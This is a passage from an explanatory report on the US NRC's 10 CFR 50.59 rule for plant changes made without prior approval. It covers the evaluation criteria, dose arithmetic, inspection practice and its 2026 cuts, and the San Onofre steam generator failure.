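A limit gives little protection if the licensee can freely change the calculation used to show compliance. The licensee could adopt a calculation that predicts a lower pressure, then use the extra margin to justify changes to the plant. The rule therefore treats the calculation as part of the facility. Changing any element of the method in the FSAR is a "departure from a method of evaluation" unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same." Switching to a different method is also a departure unless the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application."

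"Conservative" here means that the new results are closer to the limit. Suppose the FSAR's calculation of how an earthquake would shake a pipe uses a damping value of 0.5 percent. Damping measures how quickly the pipe loses the energy of the shaking. If the licensee uses 2 percent instead, the calculated stress falls further below the limit, so the change needs approval. The licensee could use 2 percent without asking if it adopted a complete analysis method that the NRC had already approved, including all its other assumptions, rather than taking only the damping value from it.

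The licensee has more freedom to change the method's inputs. If it installs a different instrument, it may use that instrument's measurement uncertainty in the existing calculation and judge the result under the other seven criteria. But removing measurement uncertainty from the calculation counts as changing the method. The rule treats inputs and methods differently because flow rates, temperatures and pressures change whenever equipment does, and the NRC did not want to review every calculation that used a new value.

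Results are "essentially the same" if the difference is within the analysis's margin of error. NEI's draft gave the example of a program that engineers had moved from a mainframe to a workstation, which changed the answers by less than 1 percent. In 2016, the NRC found another misleading passage on this point in NEI's guide. It let a licensee compare a revised method with "the previous revision of the same methodology," but the rule requires a comparison with the method currently in the FSAR. Under NEI's wording, each revision could be close to the one before it, even if the latest was far from the method in the FSAR.

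### Measuring "more than minimal"

In March 1998 the Commission told its staff that the new rule should allow minimal increases, and that "minimal" meant more than "negligible." Travers, then head of the staff, reported that engineers could not tell the two apart without numbers. The staff had looked for a single number that would suit every accident and malfunction but had not found one. They proposed to accept the existing guidance on negligible increases in NEI 96-07, which was close to the industry's reading of the old rule that the staff had rejected in 1997. The new rule also permits larger increases than that guidance describes, but the 1999 amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations did not give a figure for how much larger an increase in accident frequency could be.

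The NRC said that a change fails the frequency criterion if it moves an accident into a more frequent class, for example from events not expected during the plant's life to events expected once a year. A change that stays within its class can still fail, because the classes are so wide. An increase in frequency counts against the licensee only if it is discernible and comes from the change itself, not from uncertainty about the old figure. Some commenters asked to use the thresholds for calculated risk that the NRC had published a year earlier. The NRC refused, mainly because it had written those thresholds for changes that its own staff would review.

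For equipment malfunctions, NEI's draft guide allowed the likelihood to rise by up to a factor of two. The NRC's reviewers thought this reasonable for a single component, but asked where it applied if the component was part of something larger. In an invented example, an emergency diesel generator fails 10 times in every 1,000 attempts to start it, and a faulty breaker causes one of those failures. If the factor of two applies to the breaker, the licensee may install one that causes two failures, but if it applies to the whole generator, 20 failures are acceptable and the breaker may cause 11 of them.

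Pietrangelo answered that the level should depend on the change. If a licensee changes one component, the factor applies to that component. If the change affects redundant trains (duplicate sets of equipment that back each other up), the factor applies to a train.

The factor of two matters only when a licensee calculates a likelihood, which the NRC does not require. In most evaluations, the licensee checks whether the equipment still meets its design requirements. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one is normally acceptable if the new valve meets the same standards for quality and backup power. A change that weakens a commitment to redundancy or separation, or stresses a pipe beyond the limit in the engineering code, is more than minimal. The NRC's reviewers noted that a pump could jam at a stress well below the code limit, and NEI amended its draft to also refer to other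 design limits.

#### The arithmetic for doses

The criteria for doses are the most precise, because the FSAR already contains calculated doses and the regulations set limits to compare them with. The NRC had proposed three ways to define a minimal increase, and most commenters preferred the one it adopted. Others wanted a larger allowance, or wanted to allow any increase that stayed within the regulatory limit.

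An increase in dose is minimal if it is no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Many accidents also have a ceiling below the regulatory limit, taken from the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to review license applications. If *D* is the current dose, *L* the limit and *C* the ceiling, the new dose may not exceed the smaller of *D* + 0.1 × (*L* − *D*) and *C*. NEI (2011) kept the 10 percent test in its guide's draft appendix for plants with newer, certified designs.

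In one of the NRC's examples, an accident while handling fuel gives a person at the plant's boundary a calculated thyroid dose of 50 rem. The limit is 300 rem and the ceiling is 75. The dose may rise by up to 25 rem, a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the limit. A change that raises the dose to 70 rem needs no approval. An increase of the full 25 rem would bring the dose exactly to the ceiling, leaving almost no room for later changes.

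At a plant where the same accident would produce 25 rem, the gap is 275 rem and the allowed increase is 27.5 rem. A change that raised the dose to 65 rem, an increase of 40, would need approval, even though 65 rem is below the ceiling and below the 70 rem that the other plant could reach on its own. The 10 percent test limits the size of a single change, so a plant with a lower dose may need approval when one with a higher dose does not.

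A plant already above the ceiling can allow almost no increase in dose without approval. The NRC treated differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error, so a licensee could let a dose rise from 77 to 77.1 rem without asking, but not to 77.2.

Some commenters said that measuring from the current dose had a perverse effect. Suppose a licensee improves its plant and cuts the calculated dose from 50 to 30 rem. A later change that would raise the dose to 60 rem now needs approval, because the increase of 30 rem is more than a tenth of the 270 rem between the current dose and the limit. If the licensee had not made the improvement, it could have gone from 50 to 60 rem without approval. The final rule kept the current dose as the starting point, so an improvement can reduce a licensee's freedom to make later changes without approval.

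### Two changes from start to finish

In another of the NRC's examples, the FSAR states that a plant's cooling-water system delivers 400 gallons a minute, with 100 going to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps and 300 to the heat exchangers that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown. The licensee has bought seals of a new type that need 125 gallons a minute in total. It plans to keep the system's flow at 400 and reduce the heat exchangers' share to 275. The NRC used this case only to illustrate the criterion on barriers, so for the other steps below we assume that the new seals are as reliable as the old ones and that the technical specifications do not mention the flow.

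The change is permanent, so it is not maintenance, and no other rule governs it. The FSAR describes both flows, and the heat exchangers will receive less water than it states. This effect is adverse, so the licensee must write an evaluation.

The first question is whether the change makes accidents more frequent. A failed seal could let coolant escape from the reactor, but the new seals are no more likely to fail. The heat exchangers still meet their design requirements, so they are no more likely to malfunction. If the heat exchangers can still remove enough heat after an accident, the radiation doses stay the same. Losing the cooling water would affect the seals and heat exchangers together, but that was already true, so the change creates no new type of accident and no malfunction with a new result. The licensee recalculates how fast the plant cools down with a flow of 275 gallons a minute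 and finds that temperatures after an accident stay within their limits, so the barriers also stay within their limits. The calculation uses the same method as before with a different flow rate.

The change meets none of the criteria, so the licensee can install the seals, file the evaluation, include a summary in its next report to the NRC, and record the new flows in the FSAR. If it later wants to reduce the heat exchangers' flow again, it will start from 275 gallons.

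The second change, also from the NRC's examples, is to the control room's ventilation. If the reactor lost its coolant, radioactivity would seep into the control room, and the operators would receive 4 rem, according to the FSAR's calculations. The licensee's proposed modification would raise the dose to 4.5 rem, which is below the limit of 5 rem.

This change is also permanent, and it would affect a dose described in the FSAR. A higher dose is adverse, so the licensee evaluates the change. The gap between 4 and 5 rem is 1 rem, which allows an increase of 0.1 rem. The modification would add 0.5 rem, so it needs an amendment even if it meets none of the other seven criteria and has some benefit elsewhere in the plant.

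The NRC may well approve it, since the dose would remain within the limit. The licensee has to decide whether the modification is worth the wait and the fee, or whether its engineers can find a version that adds no more than 0.1 rem.

### Linked and undeclared changes

The seals and the new flow arrangement in the first example are arguably two changes, but evaluating them separately would make little sense. Commenters asked when a licensee could evaluate several changes together. They proposed allowing it when one change made another necessary, the changes addressed the same problem, or they were part of a single project.

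The NRC was concerned that a licensee might combine a change that needed approval with one that added safety, so that the package appeared harmless. In 1999 it agreed with many of the commenters' ideas but left the details to later guidance. The 2001 guidance for inspectors says that a licensee must review changes separately unless they are linked and cannot be separated for functional reasons. The new seals need the extra water, so the licensee can review those two changes together. It must review unrelated modifications separately, even if it plans them as one project and installs them in the same outage.

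Another commenter wanted the rule to cover only changes a licensee proposes, not "de facto" changes, where inspectors find that the plant no longer matches its FSAR. After Millstone, this would have been a large exemption. The NRC refused it, but acknowledged that nobody can get prior approval for a change that has already happened. In these cases, it treated revising the FSAR to match the plant as the licensee's "proposed change". If that revision meets any of the criteria, the licensee needs the NRC's agreement before it can resolve the mismatch this way. It doesn't need that agreement if it instead restores the plant to match the FSAR.

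The NRC illustrated this with an example of worn pumps. A plant's FSAR states that its auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators in an emergency, will deliver 700 gallons a minute, but tests show that they can now deliver only 500. The licensee repeats its safety analyses by the same method, finds that 500 gallons a minute would be enough, and revises the FSAR instead of replacing the pumps. The NRC considered this acceptable without a license amendment because the barriers' limits were not in question and it assumed, for the example, that no other requirement prevented the change.

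The plant has lost more than a quarter of the flow that the NRC originally reviewed. The safety case still works, and the licensee has recorded the loss. But the rule treats a deterioration that a licensee discovers and accepts the same as a planned improvement, if the result meets none of the criteria for requiring approval.

Two commenters asked whether they still had to evaluate changes that the NRC had prompted. The NRC answered that they did, because its requirements rarely specify how to meet them. For example, it had required plants to be able to cope with a loss of all normal and emergency AC power. A licensee might respond by connecting an extra diesel generator to its emergency electrical supply, but the new connection could make that supply less reliable.

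### Repeated small increases

Each evaluation starts from the plant as earlier changes have left it, so increases that are minimal on their own can add up. For doses, a change that uses the whole allowance takes up a tenth of the remaining gap, so after *n* such changes the gap is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> times the original. After ten, it is about 35 percent of the original.

In the fuel-handling example, the dose begins at 50 rem and the limit is 300. Without a ceiling, successive changes could raise the dose to 75 rem, then 97.5, then about 118. The tenth would bring it to about 213 rem, more than four times the starting dose. The dose would never reach the limit, because each allowed increase is smaller than the one before. With the ceiling of 75 rem, the dose can't rise any further without approval after one full-sized increase.

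However, not every accident has such a ceiling. The NRC noted in 1999 that only the regulatory limit applies when the Standard Review Plan gives no value for an accident. Its control-room example also uses no lower ceiling. In that example, a single change that raises the dose from 4 to 4.5 rem needs approval, but seven successive changes that each use the full allowance would raise it from 4 to about 4.52 rem without any application to the NRC.

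A plant is unlikely to follow that path by accident, since few modifications raise the same dose by almost exactly the permitted amount. A licensee also could not split one modification into seven parts that only work together, because it would have to evaluate them as one change. The dose is more likely to rise slowly over decades through unrelated projects, whose engineers may never compare their results with the original dose.

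Successive versions of the FSAR record how doses have changed, but they may not record how the likelihood of a malfunction has changed. If a licensee applied the factor of two to the same component three times, and measured each change from the one before, the component could end up eight times as likely to fail. Engineers usually judge the likelihood without calculating it, so there are usually no figures from which to calculate the total increase.

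The Commission's 1998 proposal would have required licensees to describe, in each FSAR update, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents and malfunctions and the margins of safety, so that NRC staff could track the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary for increases that were minimal by definition. Some pointed out that they would have to put numbers on effects they had judged only in words. The Commission agreed that the new criteria and the existing duty to keep the FSAR up to date made the burden unjustified, and it removed the requirement from the final rule.

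## Inspection and enforcement after the change is made

Because the Commission decided not to track cumulative effects, the NRC relies on licensees' own files for most of what it knows about changes it has not approved. Its inspectors may read any of those files but have time for only a small share, and they have had less time since July 2026.

### Records and reports

The NRC told its inspectors in 2001 that a completed checklist does not count as the written evaluation that 50.59 requires. The evaluation of a minor change may be brief, but another engineer must be able to follow it without asking the author. It should therefore list the documents the author consulted and state any assumptions or engineering judgment behind the conclusion.

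Although 50.59 does not require licensees to record screening decisions, the same guidance says they should, because choosing the right kind of review falls under the quality assurance program that the NRC approves for each plant. An inspector who asks about a screened-out change will therefore probably find some record of the decision.

The licensee's 24-month report to the NRC summarizes evaluations of both temporary and permanent changes. Project managers at NRC headquarters, who handle each plant's licensing, are responsible for reading this report and the FSAR updates. In 2014 the agency's Inspector General found that project managers had not always reviewed the updates for San Onofre, a plant in California, within the 90 days that NRC procedures allow, and had not always taken the 50.59 reports into account. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*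 (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) announced that a working group would write clearer instructions for these reviews. A reviewer may be able to notice an unusual change from the summaries, but needs the full evaluation to judge it, and that document stays at the plant unless someone asks for it.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They work there day to day, walk through the equipment rooms, watch the operators and respond when something breaks. Under the NRC's *Plant Modifications*, a procedure in force from January 2023, they also examined at least two temporary or permanent modifications at each site every year, with 16 to 48 hours allotted for the work.

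The NRC abolished that procedure in 2026, when it overhauled the Reactor Oversight Process, the system it has used since 2000 to inspect and rate plants. As head of the NRC's staff, King (2026) proposed the overhaul in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. He considered the procedure redundant and moved its contents into inspections of equipment, operators and engineering. Inspectors can still look at a modification during these inspections, but the annual minimum of two no longer applies.

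Residents' routine inspections shrink by a net 232 hours a year per site. They are to spend some of that time helping with inspections that regional specialists used to do alone, so they may read some 50.59 evaluations themselves. The NRC reported that seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, an improvement on previous years.

### The team inspection

Engineers from the NRC's regional offices have done most inspections of 50.59 evaluations. In 2008 the agency combined two earlier inspections into Inspection Procedure 71111.17T, under which a team visited each site every three years. The version in force from January 2017, NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), required a team to review at least 18 changes. It suggested 6 to 12 with full evaluations and 12 to 25 that the licensee had screened out or judged outside the rule.

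This work later became part of a larger inspection, NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)*. Under the July 2025 version, a team visited every four years and examined equipment, modifications and at least seven 50.59 evaluations or screenings. On July 1, 2026, the agency replaced the CETI with the *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), which two or three inspectors carry out over about two weeks.

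| In force from | Interval | Minimum 50.59 reviews per site | Hours per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 3 years | 18 | 86–106, all on 50.59 |
| July 2025 | 4 years | 7 | about 420, on engineering generally |
| July 2026 | 3 years | none | 175–210, on engineering generally |

Procedure 71111.17T is one of several older procedures that the 2026 teams can still use. A manager in the regional office chooses which ones. The new procedure allows about five hours for each 50.59 evaluation or screening, so a team that did nothing else could review 35, though that is unlikely to be typical. Of its five sample plans, three include a single 50.59 review and two include none. The plans are only illustrations, and a team that examines a large modification may read its 50.59 evaluation as part of that work.

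To choose which changes to inspect, the team can ask the licensee for a list of every 50.59 screening and evaluation from the past four years, with titles and document numbers. Under 71111.17T, inspectors pick from the list by importance to safety, contribution to risk and complexity, and ask the resident inspectors and the project manager for suggestions. A title seldom shows how complicated a change was, so the team requests more files than it needs and discards the simple ones. Under the 2026 procedure, the team also favors equipment that has been failing and subjects that the NRC has not examined recently at that site. At least 90 days before the visit, the licensee learns which procedures the team will use, but by then it has already made most of the changes on the list.

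### The case for fewer inspections

The staff wanted the new 175-hour inspection to take place every year. The Commission approved the hours but scheduled the inspection every three years, according to *Staff Requirements*, Herrera's (2026) notice of the decision. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, gives the resulting average as about 58 hours a year. The average under the previous engineering program was 280 hours a year, according to King, so this part of the inspection effort has fallen by nearly four fifths.

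Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reported a 38 percent reduction across all routine inspections. That figure was the staff's estimate for their proposal, which included a yearly engineering visit. With the Commission's changes to that visit and to a separate team inspection of how licensees correct problems, the same figures give a reduction of about 42 percent.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, justified the cuts by citing the industry's safety performance, and King's paper gives the supporting figures. The number of events each year that could have led toward an accident fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the program's first five years. The average yearly number of findings above the lowest grade has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. King also observed that licensees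 now tend to preserve their plants' existing designs rather than modify them, which would leave inspectors fewer changes to examine under 50.59.

These trends are good evidence about equipment that runs every day but weaker evidence about changes to emergency equipment, because a mistake in the evaluation of a backup pump may have no visible effect until an accident requires the pump's full flow. Inspectors are among the few people likely to find such a mistake earlier. The staff warned in their list of drawbacks that without large teams and close study of the design basis "some latent issues may be missed."

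The Commission asked for a review of the new engineering inspection after 24 months, in mid-2028. If the NRC spreads the inspections evenly over the three-year cycle, about a third of sites will not have had one by then. The Commission also suspended a planned review of the previous program, which the NRC replaced before the program's first four-year cycle ended.

### How many changes inspectors see

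Licensees do not tell the NRC how many changes they screen out, so NRC records cannot show what share of all changes get a full evaluation. Licensees request nearly five amendments a year for each reactor. Many of these concern the technical specifications and would be necessary whatever a 50.59 evaluation concluded, so the number that result from 50.59 evaluations must be lower.

NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) has the best figures on what inspectors read, covering all inspections under 71111.17T from 2013 to 2017. In those five years inspectors reviewed 3,376 samples, or roughly seven a year for each of the 100 or so reactors then operating. They recorded 94 findings, or 2.8 percent of the samples, with yearly rates from 1.3 to 4.3 percent. Inspectors worked about 210 hours per finding.

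The true rate of licensee mistakes in 50.59 decisions could be higher or lower than 2.8 percent. Until 2017 the procedure also covered permanent modifications, so some of the samples and findings concerned the engineering rather than the decision about approval. Inspectors deliberately chose complicated and important changes, where mistakes may be more common, but they did not normally record minor violations and must have missed some errors.

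Results also varied by region. In 2013, NRC inspectors recorded findings in 0.3 percent of samples in Region I, in the Northeast, and 5.8 percent in Region III, in the Midwest. Differences in how well plants applied the rule probably don't explain the whole gap. King's paper describes a wider disparity in low-level findings among the regions, which peaked that year. The NRC responded by training inspectors on which problems were serious enough to record.

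In 2017 the NRC cut each inspection from two weeks to one and moved permanent modifications to another procedure. The number of samples fell from 780 to 461, and the number of findings fell from 26 to 6. Regional representatives blamed the shorter visits and said it was hard to inspect effectively in a week. This is plausible, since inspectors also spent less time on each sample, 4.4 hours compared with 5.8 the year before. But moving the modifications would also have reduced the number of findings, and the rate of findings had been almost as low in 2014, when inspectors still had two weeks. The 2026 procedure allows a similar amount of time per review but doesn't require any.

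### Severity levels

The NRC grades most inspection findings by color according to their effect on safety. Green means very low significance, white means low to moderate, and yellow and red are progressively more serious. This scale is poorly suited to wrong 50.59 decisions. Suppose the engineer replacing the emergency pump decides that no amendment is necessary, and an inspector later finds that one was. If the new pump works well, the mistake has hardly affected risk. But it kept the NRC from reviewing the change beforehand and the plant's neighbors from asking for a hearing.

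The NRC therefore treats such a decision as an obstacle to its regulatory work and assigns it a severity level from IV, the least serious, to I. A violation that leaves the plant in a more dangerous condition still receives a more serious level. The NRC normally doesn't fine a licensee for a Level IV violation if the licensee corrects the problem. None of the 94 findings from 2013 to 2017 rated above green or Level IV.

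Violations less serious than Level IV are classed as minor. NRC inspectors found one at San Onofre, where the licensee, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators and switched from one computer program for structural analysis, ANSYS, to another, ABAQUS. In its 50.59 evaluation, the company treated the switch as an adjustment to the existing method. The inspectors concluded that it was a change to a different method, so the company should have explained whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for that use. They recorded a violation of the requirement for an adequate written evaluation but classed it as minor because they saw "no reasonable likelihood" that the change would ever have required approval.

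The case also shows that trained readers can disagree about the rule. The Inspector General found that some NRC staff thought the company had put the change in the right category, although the agency's specialists on 50.59 agreed that it had violated the rule. The Inspector General also found that the company's screening did not mention at least 14 methods listed in the FSAR that had changed with the new steam generators. In response, Dapas and colleagues planned training for inspectors and a notice reminding licensees to address every such change.

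Severe sanctions have followed when bad evaluations were part of a wider breakdown, as with the record fine for Millstone in 1997.

The 2026 overhaul may make it harder for outsiders to see the problem underlying a violation. For safety systems, inspectors are to record a green finding only if the problem had some actual effect, such as equipment that could not be relied on to work. They are to class a loss of margin without such an effect as minor, which normally keeps it out of the public inspection report, though the licensee must still correct it. The new threshold applies to the color scale, so the NRC can still assign a severity level to the 50.59 decision itself. King reported that one staff objection to the threshold went through the agency's formal disagreement process, but the NRC did not publish the objection.

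### What a sample can catch

If inspectors read 5 percent of a plant's evaluations, chosen at random, they have a 5 percent chance of reading any particular bad one. Their chance of finding at least one is about 40 percent if there are 10 bad evaluations, and reaches 95 percent only if there are 59. A small sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover that a licensee often misapplies the rule, but it is unlikely to catch a single serious mistake at a plant that usually applies it correctly.

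Inspectors look for large and complicated changes, so they find more of them than random sampling would. They are less likely to find a change that an engineer wrongly dismissed as trivial. A hypothetical plant might consider 300 changes in three years, screening out 270 and evaluating 30. A team that followed the 2017 procedure at its minimum, with 6 evaluations and 12 screenings, would read a fifth of the evaluations but only about 4 percent of the screenings. A team that reviewed one change, as in three of the 2026 sample plans, would read about 0.3 percent of the total. A change that nobody put through the process, like the early unloading of fuel at Millstone, would not be among the 300.

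Reading a bad evaluation is also no guarantee of recognizing it. NRC inspectors had reviewed San Onofre's evaluation in 2009 without finding any problem.

Fear of a penalty may not make up for the small sample of changes that inspectors review. A licensee that wrongly decides against an amendment avoids the delay and fees of applying for one. If inspectors notice, it will probably receive a Level IV violation and have to correct the problem, and it might still have to apply for the amendment. The NRC can impose a heavier sanction, even for a minor violation, if it finds that the licensee broke the rule deliberately or ignored earlier warnings. Inspectors can also widen their search when they find a serious deficiency. These powers discourage deliberate evasion, but they do little to prevent mistakes by engineers who believe a change is harmless.

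The licensee is mainly responsible for catching honest errors. A second engineer can check the evaluation, and at most plants a review group examines modifications that affect safety. If someone finds a mistake later, it should go into the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording and fixing problems. Under 71111.17T, inspectors check whether the licensee finds its own 50.59 errors this way. They can learn more about the plant from this than from the few evaluations they have time to read.

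The NRC also sends a separate team to examine the corrective action program as a whole. King proposed ending these routine visits and giving the work to resident inspectors. Over ten years, inspections of how plants identify and resolve problems had produced 972 findings, 12 of them white, but the visiting teams had found none of the 12. The Commission kept the team but cut it from four inspectors to two and reduced its visits from every two years to every three.

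## The San Onofre steam generators, 2004 to 2015

The best-documented case of NRC inspectors passing a poor 50.59 evaluation comes from San Onofre, a plant on the California coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in the plant's two working reactors in 2010 and 2011, and the NRC approved only a few parts of the change. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new steam generators leaked, and neither reactor ran again.

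San Onofre had pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under so much pressure that it stays liquid. The hot water flows from the reactor through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator and back. Separate water around the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. Each reactor had two steam generators, each about 65 feet tall.

The reactor cooling water inside the tubes is radioactive, and the steam outside them leaves the containment building for the turbine. If a tube breaks, that water can escape by the same route. The tube walls are therefore part of the barrier between the fuel and the environment, and a tube rupture is one of the accidents that an operator must show its plant can withstand.

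### What Edison changed

The original steam generators had deteriorated, and Edison expected them to wear out before the reactors' licenses expired in 2022. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) gives the fullest account of what Edison did next. In February 2004 Edison applied to California's utility regulator for approval to replace the generators, at an expected cost of about $680 million. That September it hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan to build four new ones.

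Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would make the replacement under 50.59. The new steam generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each weighed 643.6 tons, 23.6 tons more than before, and held 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of Alloy 690, which resists corrosion better than the Alloy 600 in the first generation of US steam generators. Edison also listed a forged shell, a better material for the tube supports and improved anti-vibration bars.

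Each tube rises from the bottom of the steam generator, bends in a U at the top and goes back down. According to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, seven plates held the straight parts of the tubes in the new design, and six sets of anti-vibration bars steadied the tube bundle. The bars ran between the curved parts of the tubes. The tubes were three quarters of an inch across, with gaps of a quarter of an inch between them.

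Edison applied for amendments where the replacement changed the technical specifications on tube inspection and repair and on peak containment pressure after an accident. It screened everything else and decided that only three changes, all to calculations, needed a full evaluation. The first was the switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS for stresses in the reactor coolant system. In the second, Edison took its earthquake analysis of the parts inside the reactor vessel from a different technical report. In the third, it analyzed the thinning of tube walls by new methods, including hand calculations in place of one of the programs.

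In the evaluation, Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth, on methods of evaluation. It had screened out the extra tubes, the new alloy and the new bars, so it never evaluated whether they made a malfunction more likely.

Using 50.59 for such a large job was normal. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule, while six had obtained an amendment first. Only about one screened change in a hundred gets a full evaluation. The Inspector General put the averages at about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor per year.

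### The 2009 inspection

Three inspectors from the NRC's regional office in Texas visited San Onofre from August 24 to September 4, 2009, for a routine inspection of 50.59 decisions. They reviewed 35 items, including Edison's screening and evaluation of the Unit 2 steam generators. Installation was about to begin, so a serious objection could have delayed it.

The inspector who reviewed the steam generators was on roughly his second 50.59 inspection and had come to the job straight from college. He and the team leader had qualified as inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third member was still qualifying. He recalled spending two or three days on the documents, going through the screening line by line and asking Edison's engineers for the calculations behind it. Nobody on the team was an expert in ABAQUS or ANSYS, but he remembered discussing Edison's claim that the two programs gave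 results within 1 percent of each other.

The team found nothing wrong. In March 2010 the NRC relied partly on that result when it reported on the whole Unit 2 replacement project, again with no significant findings. Edison finished installing the steam generators in Unit 2 that April and those in Unit 3 in February 2011.

### The leak and its cause

On January 31, 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 after learning that coolant was leaking into one of its new steam generators, which had run for 11 months. Edison estimated the dose from the leak to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit.

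One tube had leaked, but more than 100 others had significant wear from rubbing against neighboring tubes. In March, eight tubes failed pressure tests, according to the NRC (2012). Those tubes could have broken in some accidents, so the danger was greater than the leak's tiny radiation dose suggests. Unit 2 was already shut for refueling, and inspections there found two tubes with similar wear.

The tubes had worn because they vibrated. A mixture of steam and water flows past them, and if it flows fast enough, each small movement of a tube changes the flow in a way that pushes the tube further. The vibration then grows until the tube hits something. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability. At San Onofre the tubes vibrated in the plane of their U-bends. The anti-vibration bars blocked movement out of that plane, but within it the tubes could slide along the bars unless the bars pressed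 firmly against them. Mitsubishi concluded that the bars had pressed too weakly.

Nobody had seen this form of instability in a nuclear steam generator before, according to Dapas and colleagues. Designers in the United States and Japan guarded against out-of-plane vibration, which was more likely, and assumed that the same measures would prevent in-plane vibration.

Mitsubishi had also miscalculated the flow, using a computer code called FIT-III. The code predicted milder conditions than actually occurred, so the design appeared to have much more margin against vibration than it did. In a press release, the NRC (2012) named manufacturing problems as a contributing cause along with the faulty modeling.

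The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had questioned FIT-III's results, and whether it was the right code to use, "on numerous occasions" during the design. They eventually accepted Mitsubishi's design. Mitsubishi's consultants raised concerns about the code too, and the company did not rigorously evaluate every concern. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design, which violated the agency's quality assurance rules rather than 50.59. It rated the violation white for Unit 3 and green for Unit 2, where no tube had leaked.

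### The restart dispute

In March 2012 the NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, which recorded what the company had agreed to do before restarting either reactor. In October Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for at most 150 days and then inspecting the tubes again.

By then Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had petitioned the NRC, arguing that Edison should have obtained a license amendment before replacing the steam generators. It also argued that the NRC's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a license amendment, which would entitle the public to request a hearing. The commissioners referred the first argument to their staff and the second to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel that decides licensing disputes.

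On May 13, 2013, the board agreed with Friends of the Earth about the restart. The commissioners had not asked the board whether replacing the steam generators had required a license amendment. By then, Edison had applied for an amendment to lower Unit 2's licensed maximum power to 70 percent. It proposed this after NRC staff asked how the unit would meet the technical specifications, which required the tubes to be sound at any power up to the licensed maximum.

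On June 7, 2013, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. The NRC had not finished reviewing the restart plan or the amendment request. The Commission later vacated the board's decision because the closure had made the dispute moot, so the decision is not binding precedent. Dapas and colleagues rejected the board's reasoning in 2015. In their view, the letter only required Edison to comply with its existing license, whereas an amendment gives a licensee more authority or alters the license's terms.

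### What the Inspector General found

The NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 30 NRC employees and four people from Edison, and published three findings in October 2014. The first was that the 2009 inspectors had missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses in Edison's documents. The office asked two NRC branch chiefs with expertise in 50.59 to read the Unit 2 package, and both thought an inspection should have caught at least some of the problems.

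They objected to Edison's unsupported general statements, such as its claim that the new materials were a "vast improvement" in resistance to corrosion and wear. Their most serious criticism was that Edison had screened out parts of the replacement that it should have evaluated. Edison had redone several analyses to show that the new equipment still met its requirements, and under the guidance that the NRC had endorsed, a change that needs such reanalysis counts as adverse and therefore requires an evaluation.

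One of the branch chiefs said the documents alone would have given him "absolutely no reasonable assurance" that Edison could pass a 50.59 inspection, but he could not tell from them whether Edison had needed a license amendment. The reviewers also noted that a routine inspection did not allow enough hours to review a package of this size.

Edison's screening also failed to mention at least 14 changed methods. A senior inspector who compared the screening with the FSAR thought that Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes listed in one section. NRC headquarters replied that it did not have enough information to tell whether Edison had replaced those codes, and that some of the changes might not have required evaluation.

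The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept Edison's decision, but did not find that they had been wrong. Edison's records were too incomplete to settle the question, and by 2014 NRC managers saw little reason to spend money investigating a closed plant.

The second finding concerned the augmented inspection team, specialists the NRC sent to San Onofre after the leak. The team reported in July 2012 that Edison had reviewed the major design changes in accordance with 50.59, but it left ten items open, one of which covered two changes of method. The team closed that item in November, reasoning that other plants had used ABAQUS in "similar applications," although the rule specifies the "intended" application.

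Several of the team's examples came from research reports, which the acting head of the NRC's reactor licensing office said were not approvals. The regional office defended the decision by citing Comanche Peak, a Texas plant where the NRC had accepted ABAQUS for calculating how pipes respond to a rupture. The inspector who had closed the matter conceded that his inspection plan was "probably flawed" because he had not looked for explicit approval of the intended use.

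The team also never recorded a conclusion on whether the replacement had needed an amendment. Its leader told investigators that the team had "essentially" decided no amendment was necessary, but that it could have missed something. Dapas and colleagues later described this as a determination that Edison had complied with 50.59, which is firmer than the leader's account. The acting head of the licensing office had told the Inspector General that he could not conclude either way.

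The Inspector General's third finding was that the NRC often reviewed FSAR updates late. Two branches at headquarters had reviewed only five of 21 recent updates on time, and nine updates had waited more than a year for review. Over about a decade, the NRC had documented reviews of only two of San Onofre's six updates. A former regional manager said that Edison had changed the original steam generators many times in 25 years without recording those changes in the FSAR. If so, the FSAR was an unreliable baseline for judging the replacements.

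### "Like for like" and Edison's defense

Friends of the Earth accused Edison of negligence and argued that both reactors had the same faulty design. In an analysis that the group published, the consultancy Fairewinds charged that Edison had planned an in-kind replacement to avoid an amendment. Industry and news articles had also called the new steam generators "like for like."

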